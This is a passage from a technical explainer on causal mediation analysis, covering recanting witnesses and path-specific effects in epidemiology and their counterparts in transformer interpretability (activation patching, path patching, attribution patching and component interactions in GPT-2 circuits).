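But the rule stipulates that paths share their interactions equally, which is only a convention, as it was with one mediator. In the invented model, $p_1$ interacts with $p_2$ and with $p_{12}$, and each interaction is worth 2. The average adds half of each interaction to $p_1$'s own effect of 1, so the shortcut gets $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. Removing the shortcut while everything else works would lower the output by 5, not 3. Daniel and colleagues note that with one mediator, the averages equal the effects that researchers would see in a particular randomised experiment, but they know of no similarly intuitive interpretation for two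 or more.

The averages can also depend on how finely we divide the system. Suppose a model's output is 6 when three paths are all on and 0 otherwise. Averaging gives each path 2. If we count two of them as a single path, the remaining one gets 3, although the model hasn't changed. In a neural network, a researcher can treat single attention heads, whole layers or something else as the mediators, and the shortcut's average share could change with that choice.

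An alternative is to list the interactions instead of dividing them. In the invented model, each path contributes 1 on its own and the two interactions contribute 2 each. These terms add up to 8, and no order has to be chosen. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* takes this approach with population data, reporting separate terms for the interaction between the exposure and each mediator and for the interaction among all three. The list can be long, however, since four paths can have up to 11 interactions and eight paths up to 247.

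For a shortcut test, we can often shorten the list by putting all the shortcut paths in one set and all the other paths in another. Steen and Vansteelandt define pure and total effects for any such pair of sets, so the three-part decomposition from the one-mediator case applies again. In the invented model, the shortcut alone contributes 1, the other three paths together contribute 3, and the interaction between the two sets is 4. With only two sets to switch, there are only two possible orders. This seems to me the better choice for measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut, because the other paths' individual shares don't matter for that. The researcher does have to decide beforehand which paths belong to the shortcut.

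### The recanting witness

Order dependence is a problem even if we know every output. In medicine there is a further problem, because researchers cannot observe most of these outputs. To isolate the path through $M_1$ alone, $M_1$ has to take the value $M_1(1)$ where it feeds $Y$ and the value $M_1(0)$ where it feeds $M_2$. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. A variable $R$, other than the exposure itself, is a recanting witness if there is

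- a path from the exposure to $R$ in the effect subgraph,
- a path from $R$ to the outcome in the effect subgraph, and
- another path from $R$ to the outcome that is not in the effect subgraph.

Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug with harsh side effects. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

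Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must be at its AZT level where it harms the patient and at its no-AZT level where it leads to antibiotics. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can keep them at their no-AZT level.

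We can't determine the effect from population data when there is a recanting witness, because it depends on how $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ are paired within each person. Avin and colleagues prove this by constructing two populations that no experiment could distinguish. We can illustrate their construction with a drug that affects whether patients have a fever. Patients become dehydrated exactly when they have a fever. Anyone with a fever or dehydration goes to hospital, and half of the people with neither also go. In both populations, two thirds of patients have a fever without the drug and one third have it with the drug.

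In population A, the drug cures everyone who would have had a fever and gives one to everyone else. In population B, one third of patients have a fever with or without the drug, one third never have one, and the drug cures the remaining third. Any trial would produce the same results in both populations, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

To isolate the drug's effect along the path from fever to dehydration to hospital, we use fever's no-drug value where it sends patients to hospital directly and its with-drug value where it causes dehydration. Without the drug, 5/6 of patients go to hospital in both populations. In population A, everyone has a fever under one condition or the other, so everyone goes to hospital under these mixed values and the path-specific effect is 1/6. In population B, one third of patients have no fever under either condition and half of those stay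 at home, so 5/6 still go to hospital and the effect is zero.

With one mediator, researchers could identify the effects by assuming cross-world independence. A similar assumption would make little sense here, because $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ are two values of the same variable in the same person and share that person's background factors. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, note that effects involving both values generally cannot be identified even in a structural-equation model with independent error terms, which would be enough with one mediator.

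Avin and colleagues also prove the converse. If there is no recanting witness, and no hidden factor affects more than one variable, then experiments are enough to calculate the path-specific effect. Every effect of this kind is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the exposure. With two mediators, we can therefore estimate the effects of the direct path and the path through $M_2$ alone from data, but not the effect of either path through $M_1$. Daniel and colleagues count 32 versions of these effects and find that only eight are identifiable without further assumptions about how $M_1(0)$ and $M_1(1)$ are related.

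The result also shows the limits of separating an exposure into components, the approach that Robins and colleagues developed. Suppose a drug has one ingredient that acts on $M_1$, another that acts on $M_2$ and a third that acts directly on the outcome. We can block any arrow from the exposure by leaving out the matching ingredient. But the paths $x \to M_1 \to Y$ and $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$ both start with the arrow $x \to M_1$, so no choice of ingredients will separate them. Robins and colleagues accordingly find that their approach and the nested-counterfactual approach stay closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

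A researcher can't avoid the problem by studying $M_2$ and ignoring $M_1$. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) points out that ordinary direct and indirect effects have a recanting witness whenever the exposure affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. $M_1$ is such a variable, so measuring the whole effect through $M_2$ requires $M_1$ to change where it feeds $M_2$ and stay at baseline where it feeds $Y$.

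### Coarser effects and stronger assumptions

The simplest response is to choose effects that don't require separating the paths through the witness. Zhou and Wodtke (2025) describe two ways to do this in a paper also called *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. One is to treat all the mediators as a single block and divide the total effect into the part that goes through the block and the part that doesn't. In the invented model, if we switch on the direct path first, it contributes 1 and the block contributes 7. The other way is to separate out the path through $M_2$ alone but keep the two paths through $M_1$ together. Continuing in the same order, the direct path contributes 1, the path through $M_2$ alone contributes 1, and the paths through $M_1$ contribute 6. That 6 includes both the shortcut and the legitimate use of "not", which we wanted to separate.

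Merging paths can hide the direction of an effect. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies of whether good prenatal care reduces preterm births by preventing preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Earlier analyses estimated that care *increased* the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia. A possible explanation is that care also prompts some women to stop smoking, and withdrawal symptoms may make preeclampsia worse. The indirect effect through preeclampsia combines this path with the path on which care prevents preeclampsia in other ways. If the smoking path is stronger, the combined effect appears harmful even if the other path is beneficial.

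Researchers who want separate effects for each path can instead make assumptions about how $M_1(0)$ and $M_1(1)$ are related. The simplest assumption is that the exposure changes $M_1$ by the same amount in everyone with the same measured background, so that knowing one value gives the other. Le and colleagues show that, with linear equations for both mediators and the outcome, the path-specific effects are then identifiable even if the mediators interact. But assuming a constant change is a strong claim about individuals that the data cannot confirm.

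Daniel and colleagues prefer to vary the assumption and see how much the answer changes. They introduce a parameter for the proportion of the unexplained variation in $M_1$ that a person carries over from one exposure condition to the other, and repeat the analysis for values from 0 to 1. This is more honest than choosing one value, but it may produce a wide range of answers, and it doesn't test other assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounding.

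### Random draws in place of individual values

Interventional effects avoid the problem by changing what researchers measure. We give each person a random draw from the distribution of mediator values under a given exposure, rather than the value that person would have had under it. We then compare average outcomes between draws from the distributions under the two exposures. We don't need to know which two values belong to the same person. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) developed a version for several mediators in which the parts add up to the total effect, even if researchers don't know which mediator affects which. *Comparing standard and technology-assisted peer-delivered CBT for perinatal depression* recently applied this approach to a therapy trial.

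The main criticism of interventional indirect effects is that they can be non-zero even when the mediator transmits no effect in any individual. Suppose a drug gives a random half of the patients who take it a rash, and only treated patients without a rash take a supplement. The supplement helps only people with a rash. Nobody who takes it has one, so the drug doesn't help anyone through the supplement.

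To calculate the interventional effect, however, we choose at random which half of the treated patients get the supplement. A quarter of patients then have both the rash and the supplement, and they benefit. If we draw from the distribution for untreated patients, nobody gets the supplement and nobody benefits, so the interventional effect is 1/4. This predicts what would happen if someone handed out supplements in this way, which may be useful for planning a policy, but it doesn't show that the drug works through the supplement.

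The error arises because the random draw breaks the link between a person's rash and their use of the supplement. Similarly, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) note in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* that when a nested counterfactual uses the recanting witness's value twice, both uses must refer to the same person's value. Independent draws would lose what that person's mediator and outcome have in common.

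Recanting-twin effects, which Iván Díaz introduced in 2023, use random draws more sparingly. The witness keeps the person's own value on one path, and a random draw from its distribution (the "twin") replaces it on the other. Le and colleagues explain that the total effect then splits into five parts, one for each of the four paths and a fifth that reflects the witness's involvement in two of them. The fifth part is zero if any of the arrows $x \to M_1$, $M_1 \to M_2$ or $M_1 \to Y$ is missing, because $M_1$ is then not a witness.

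A recanting-twin effect is always zero when its path transmits nothing in any individual, unlike the interventional effect in the supplement example. It also has the same sign as the natural path-specific effect if the path works in the same direction for everyone. These two effects are equal when the outcome is linear in the mediators and the mediators do not interact.

Le and colleagues simulated what happens when these conditions fail. Across 320 settings in four scenarios, the recanting-twin and natural effects disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and about the ranking of paths in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two values, which researchers cannot estimate from any data. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a shortcut contributes more than the intended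 reasoning, because answering that requires ranking the paths. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues provide bounds, calculable from data, on the size of the discrepancy.

### Proxies for what nobody measured

Two methods from 2026 address another weakness of standard estimates of path-specific effects, which assume that researchers have measured the witness and all the relevant confounders. In the prenatal-care example, experiences of violence or discrimination might influence care, smoking, preeclampsia and preterm birth, but birth records don't include them. Bai and colleagues use two measured variables as proxies for such hidden factors. One proxy can be related to the treatment and the other to the outcome, but both must not have certain direct links to the remaining variables. The proxies must also vary enough with the hidden factors to carry all the relevant information about them,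 a condition that statisticians call completeness.

Wu and colleagues adapt the idea to cases in which the recanting witness is hidden. Their proxies for the witness must satisfy a completeness condition, which, if all the variables are categorical, requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the witness. Like Bai and colleagues, they must still assume a form of cross-world independence.

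Both methods estimate only the effect of the path through $M_2$ alone, which avoids the witness. They can do this with poorer data, but they do not separate the two paths through $M_1$, so they would not help us distinguish the shortcut use of "not" from its legitimate use. The two methods also define this effect differently. Bai and colleagues switch the path off while all the others are on, and Wu and colleagues switch it on while all the others are off. In the invented model, these definitions give effects of 3 and 1, respectively.

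A trained network doesn't need these substitutes, because path patching lets us send one saved value of $M_1$ to $Y$ and the other to $M_2$. But the shortcut's contribution in the invented model would still be 1, 3 or 5, depending on which other paths were on.

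## How are these effects computed in a trained network?

The usual method is activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input and overwrite part of its computation with values saved from another. Take two copies of a film review that differ only in the actor's name. One copy has a neutral name, and the other has the name that went with positive reviews in training. To measure how much of the name's influence passes through one attention head, we would

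1. run the classifier on both copies, saving the head's activation and the output each time;
2. run it again on the neutral copy, but overwrite the head's activation with the one saved from the other copy;
3. let every later component recompute from the altered activation, and record the new output;
4. subtract the original output for the neutral copy, and average the result over many pairs of reviews.

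The two copies need the same number of tokens so that the saved activations line up with the positions where they are inserted.

Researchers usually call the two inputs clean and corrupted. The model shows the behaviour of interest on the clean input, and the corrupted input lacks whatever prompts that behaviour. Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives the pure indirect effect, while noising gives the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. In the earlier model with output $x + 2m + 3xm$, denoising $m$ raises the output from 0 to 2, and noising it lowers the output from 6 to 1, a drop of 5.

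These labels assume that the corrupted input is the baseline. Some studies instead use the ordinary prompt as the baseline and patch in activations from an edited one. This looks like noising but gives the pure indirect effect of the edit. It is safer to check which input supplied everything except the patched component. The indirect effect is pure if that input was the baseline and total if it was the alternative.

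*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) gives a simple example of denoising. Poonia and Jain told small language models to answer exam questions as a particular kind of student, such as a "good student" or an "Asian student", so that two prompts differed by a single token. For questions that a model got right with one persona and wrong with the other, they ran the prompt that led to the wrong answer and patched in activations from the prompt that led to the right one. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 had the largest effects.

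Because of how the questions were selected, this result shows where the persona acts when it changes an answer, but not how often it changes one. Over all the questions, personas with negative attributes lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones.

### Gender bias and grammar: the early applications

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application to language models, and it studied gender bias in GPT-2. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions into prompts like "The nurse said that". The outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In their worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse"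 with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

They used these prompts to study individual neurons. For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The edit changed "she" to "he". To measure a pure indirect effect, they ran the original sentence but gave a head the attention weights it had in the edited one. These weights determine how much the head draws on each earlier word.

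In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads, chosen one at a time for the largest additional effect, matched the effect of patching all 144. The first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the contributions of those 134 could cancel out. Vig and colleagues used a selected set of sentences, dropping those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This raised the average total effect in GPT-2 small from 0.115 to 0.249.

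They also found little interaction between the attention heads and the rest of the model. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. Each head's indirect effect was similar whether they used the original sentence or the edited one as the background (a regression slope of 1.04, with an $R^2$ of 0.78). The sum of the heads' separate effects was also close to the effect of patching all of them at once, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model.

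Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of sentences. Changing one pronoun only slightly changes the activations of the head and the rest of the model, so the interaction between them has to be small. So the result doesn't show that attention heads are independent in general. Even on the gender-bias task, they found a rank correlation of only 0.603 between the noising and denoising scores of GPT-2 small's heads. Part of that disagreement may come from heads with effects near zero, whose ranks can change easily.

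Neurons gave very different results. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but patching all of them together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically. But some of this gap could come from their outcome measure, which is a ratio. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.04, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply it by about 50, even with no interaction on the log-odds scale.

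In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They found that models used two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence, and similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. Larger models did not necessarily prefer the correct verb more strongly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies of such shared mechanisms have rarely compared individual attention heads.

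### Path patching: one component, two values

Overwriting a component changes the value for everything that takes it as input. This is a problem in the four-path example because $M_1$, which registers "not", feeds both the output (the shortcut) and the conflict measure $M_2$ (part of the intended reasoning). The equations in that example were $M_1 = x$, $M_2 = x + M_1$ and $Y = x + M_1 + M_2 + 2M_1M_2$.

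Path patching changes the value that one component sends to another while its other recipients keep the original. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small works out who receives an object in a sentence. They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and one or more receivers, which are either inputs to later heads or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

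1. Run the model on the new input and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original input and save all the activations.
3. Run it on the original input with the sender set to its new value and every other attention head frozen at its original value. Record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run it on the original input once more, overwriting only the receivers with the recorded values, and recompute everything after them.

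In the four-path example, suppose the original input is the one without "not" and the sender is $M_1$. If the receiver is the output, the third run keeps $M_2$ at 0 and gives $Y = 1$, the effect of the shortcut path. If the receiver is $M_2$, the third run gives $M_2 = 1$. The fourth run uses that value with $M_1$ back at 0 and again gives $Y = 1$, which is the effect of the path through both mediators.

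| Change made to the run without "not" | $M_1$ as read by $Y$ | $M_1$ as read by $M_2$ | $M_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch $M_1$ everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Patch only what $M_1$ sends to $Y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch only what $M_1$ sends to $M_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching all of $M_1$ gives 4, the sum of 1 from each path and 2 from their interaction. Setting $M_1$ to a single value cannot separate these effects, because both components that read $M_1$ would receive that value. Path patching can separate them because it also freezes $M_2$ or carries the new value of $M_2$ into another run.

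$M_1$ is a recanting witness here, so we could not separate these two effects using population data. In a network, we have saved both values of $M_1$ from the same matched pair of inputs, so we can pass a different value to each component that reads it. We still have to choose between pure and total effects. The shortcut's effect is 1 here, but it would be 5 if we patched the run with "not" instead.

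Studies differ in what they mean by a direct path. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but recompute the MLP layers, so a "direct" path from a head to the output can still pass through MLPs. Poonia and Jain use a stricter version. They subtract a component's corrupted output from the residual stream and add its clean output just before the model's final normalisation step, so the change doesn't affect any later layer. They found that only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. The early layers, which had large effects under ordinary patching, acted entirely through later ones. Both versions measure a component's direct effect on the output, which is part of the input's indirect effect through that component.

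Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For example, take a network that computes $A = f_0(x) + x$ and then $f_1(A) + A$. Writing this out in full gives

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

with one copy of $x$ for each of its four paths. Setting a copy to the reference input or the counterfactual input switches that path off or on, and the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect. In our example, the four copies are the switches $p_0$, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_{12}$, so we can compute all 16 outputs.

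A claim about which paths matter can be tested by feeding the counterfactual input to all the supposedly unimportant paths. If the claim is right, the output should not change. This test was applied to a standard explanation of how a small transformer repeats a phrase it has already seen, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" after the name has appeared once. The 15 paths in the simplest version of the explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%. One reason for the gap was that an attention head in the explanation also promoted words merely because they had appeared before.

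A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may be sufficient too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which any group containing most of the voters predicts the result. In the model $Y = \max(x, m)$, the claim that only the intended reasoning matters would score 100%, because the output stays at 1 when we switch off the shortcut. The claim that only the shortcut matters would also score 100%. To rule out a shortcut, a researcher also has to switch on its paths alone and check that the output doesn't change.

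### Choices that change the answer

The corrupted input determines which components a patching experiment can detect. In Wang and colleagues' task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The sentence can be corrupted by swapping the two names or by using three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a head that responds to repetition ranked second out of 144 under noising with unrelated names, but outside the top 26 with swapped names. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so swapping changes the head's response less. The rank correlation between noising and denoising scores in GPT-2 small was 0.919 with swapped names and about 0.51 with unrelated ones.

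To test whether a particular actor's name biases the film-review classifier's label, replacing that name with another actor's is better than replacing it with "the lead actor". With "the lead actor", the test also picks out components that recognise names in general, which the classifier may need for legitimate reasons.

Adding random noise to the input corrupts it more broadly than a matched edit does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two on prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. The probability of a number was normally 88.1%. It fell to 82.5% when they gave one attention head a noisy version of the input, but stayed at 88.0% when they gave the head a different number. They suggest the head helps recognise that the previous token is a number, whichever number it is. Noise can also push activations outside the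 range that the rest of the network normally handles, so some of its effects may be artefacts.

**Replacement value.** Researchers can take the new activation from a matched run, set it to zero, or set it to its average over a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Using the average keeps that constant and removes only what varies between inputs. The choice of inputs matters, however. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' main task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a repetition had occurred, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

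Zero and the average are both fixed values, as in a controlled direct effect, and may not match the mediator's value on any real input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that replacing a component with its average therefore doesn't define a pure effect or an interaction. The choice of replacement can also change the result substantially. In the model $x + 2m + 3xm$ with "not" present, replacing $m = 1$ with its baseline value of 0 lowers the output by 5. If half of the test sentences contain a conflict, the average of $m$ is 0.5, and replacing $m$ with that lowers the output by only 2.5. A matched run seems the best default for measuring how much an answer depends on a cue, because both values of the mediator come from inputs we chose.

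**Token position.** A transformer computes a separate activation at every token, so we can patch a component at one position or at all of them. Poonia and Jain found that patching the first MLP layer at the persona token alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. In later layers, the effect of patching that one token quickly faded. An experiment that patches only the actor's name could therefore miss a shortcut in later layers, after attention heads have copied the information to other positions. Patching every position avoids this problem but doesn't show which positions hold the information.

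**Output metric.** The choice of scale can greatly change the size of an effect. By Vig and colleagues' measure, changing "nurse" to "man" has a total effect of about 93, while changing "man" to "nurse" has one of about −0.99. On a log scale, the effects are about 4.5 and −4.5. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other metrics and found the same broad patterns, but the size of the differences was less stable. On their pronoun sentences, the total effect was about four times as large in GPT-2's biggest version as in GPT-2 small by the original measure, but only 13% larger by total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability.

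Measuring only the correct option's logit can also hide an effect. Poonia and Jain measure the change in that logit minus the average change over all four options. If patching lowers the logit of each of the three wrong options by 4 and leaves the correct one unchanged, their measure is 3. A component's effects on different examples can also cancel when averaged, as total effects can. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that can't cancel, such as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves.

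### What gradient approximations save and what they miss

Exact patching needs at least one extra run for every component and every pair of inputs. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs takes 144,000 patched runs, and testing connections between components takes many more. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. For denoising, the estimate is

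$$\text{PIE} \approx (M(1) - M(0)) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M},$$

with the gradient taken in the baseline run. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component at once. To estimate the total indirect effect instead, we take the gradient in the alternative run. In the model $x + 2m + 3xm$, the two gradients are 2 and 5, and both estimates are exact because the output is linear in $m$ once $x$ is fixed.

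The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the whole change. Suppose the output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(m - 0.5)}},$$

which is nearly flat around $m = 0$ and $m = 1$ but rises steeply in between. Moving $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by almost 1, but the slope at $m = 0$ predicts a rise of about 0.0009. A component with this kind of response would look irrelevant. Transformers contain functions that can saturate in this way, including the one that turns attention scores into weights.

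*Unboxing the Black Box* describes two extensions. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves, and a later version integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful to the model. Averaging the slope over many values of $m$ between 0 and 1 would recover the full effect in this example, but each added value requires another pass through the network.

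Researchers can use gradients to list candidate components, then check them by exact patching. This check can reveal only false positives, because a shortcut component that the gradient approximation scores near zero never reaches the list. A claim that no shortcut exists therefore requires exact patching of at least some low-scoring components.

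## How much do interactions between components distort the results?

Exact patching avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but the score it gives a component still depends on the state of the rest of the network. Patching a head during a run on the clean input (noising) can have a very different effect from patching it during a run on the corrupted input (denoising). The difference between the two effects is the interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its size varies widely between experiments. It hardly changed the ranking of heads in some, but in another, the head ranked first of 144 under noising was ranked 133rd under denoising.

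### Where the interaction comes from

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries the signals that bypass the component. For an attention head, these signals are the running total from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

Let $z'$ be the value of the stream just after the component when the model runs on the corrupted input. Switching to the clean input changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to the stream to produce the output. The four runs then give

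$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{corrupted run:} \quad & \Psi(z') \\
\text{denoising:} \quad & \Psi(z' + \delta_M) \\
\text{noising:} \quad & \Psi(z' + \delta_B) \\
\text{clean run:} \quad & \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B).
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the pure indirect effect (denoising minus corrupted) from the total indirect effect (clean minus noising) leaves

$$INT = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) + \Psi(z').$$

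The four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram. The interaction compares the effect of moving along one side, where the bypass is clean, with the effect of moving along the opposite side, where it is corrupted. These effects differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the component's direction changes as the bypass changes. A change in slope is a second derivative, and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice gives

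$$INT = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore curvature multiplied by the two activation changes.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose $\Psi(z) = z + z^2$, with $z' = 0$, $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 2$. The component raises the output by 2 when the bypass is corrupted (from 0 to 2) and by 6 when it is clean (from 6 to 12). The interaction is the difference between these effects, 4, which equals the second derivative (2) times the two changes (1 and 2). If both changes are ten times smaller, the interaction falls a hundredfold to 0.04, while the total effect falls only from 12 to 0.39, so the interaction's share of the total drops from 33% to 10%.

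The formula also shows that the interaction is zero if either the component's output or the bypass is the same for both inputs. The same is true if the effects of the two changes add up, as they do when $\Psi$ is linear (plus a constant) over the parallelogram.

The second condition usually holds in transformers compiled with Tracr, which converts human-written programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with another that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than $10^{-5}$ for any component and input pair.

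Researchers use compiled models to evaluate methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### What each direction of patching misses

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit in a trained model, the one in GPT-2 small for indirect-object identification. The task is to complete a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the name of the recipient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right.

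*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) summarises the circuit's algorithm in three steps. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others write a signal against that name, and the last group uses the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect the repeated name and pass on its position |
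| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Write to the output; identified by their effect after removal of the name movers |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts used the same sentence templates with unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The table gives results for six heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

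| Head | Group | Pure indirect (rank) | Total indirect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
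| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 alone in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it alone in a clean run (noising) reduces performance by only 0.294. Noising L9H6 even improves the answer, so this more common method would make L9H6, one of the three name movers, look harmful.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. L5H5 and L8H6 supply a signal that later heads use, so they contribute almost nothing unless those later heads are also working on the clean sentence. Nine heads detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all of them in the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 that high.

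Even when these averages are accurate, they can poorly predict what a head does on a single sentence, because the effects vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Similar inputs suppress interactions, and can hide components

The rank correlation between pure and total indirect effects shows how much the choice of direction matters. It depends strongly on how much the two inputs differ:

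| Task | Difference between the inputs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect objects | All names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | All names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Naming a later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
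| Naming a later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest values may exaggerate the problem, because larger models have more heads with effects near zero, whose ranks are close to arbitrary. But known circuit heads in GPT-2 small also show large shifts, so noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Choosing very similar inputs may reduce interactions, but it can also remove the effects of components that matter. When the names are only swapped, the repetition-sensitive head L5H5 and the other three induction heads drop out of the top 26 under noising. Interactions may therefore be small because the inputs are so similar, rather than because the network is simple.

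This matters for shortcut tests, which typically use pairs that differ only in the cue. If two film reviews differ only in the actor's name, the opinion stays fixed in all four patching runs. The measured interaction is then between different routes through which the name influences the output, so it doesn't measure whether the name matters more when the opinion is unclear. Testing that would take four reviews, pairing each of two names with each of two opinions, and comparing the name's effect across opinions.

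### Patching several components at once

Researchers often score components individually, use the scores to select a group, and then patch or ablate the whole group. Ablating a component removes its contribution, for example by overwriting its activation with zero or an average. The effect of intervening on the group can differ from the sum of the individual scores.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score for correct years by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

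They call this extra 0.216 a cross-interaction. Let $Y(C)$ be the output of a clean run in which every component in the set $C$ is patched, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the output with nothing patched. For any set,

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} TIE(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \geq 2} xINT(T).$$

The second sum has a term for every pair in the set, every triple, and so on. For a pair,

$$xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A, B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

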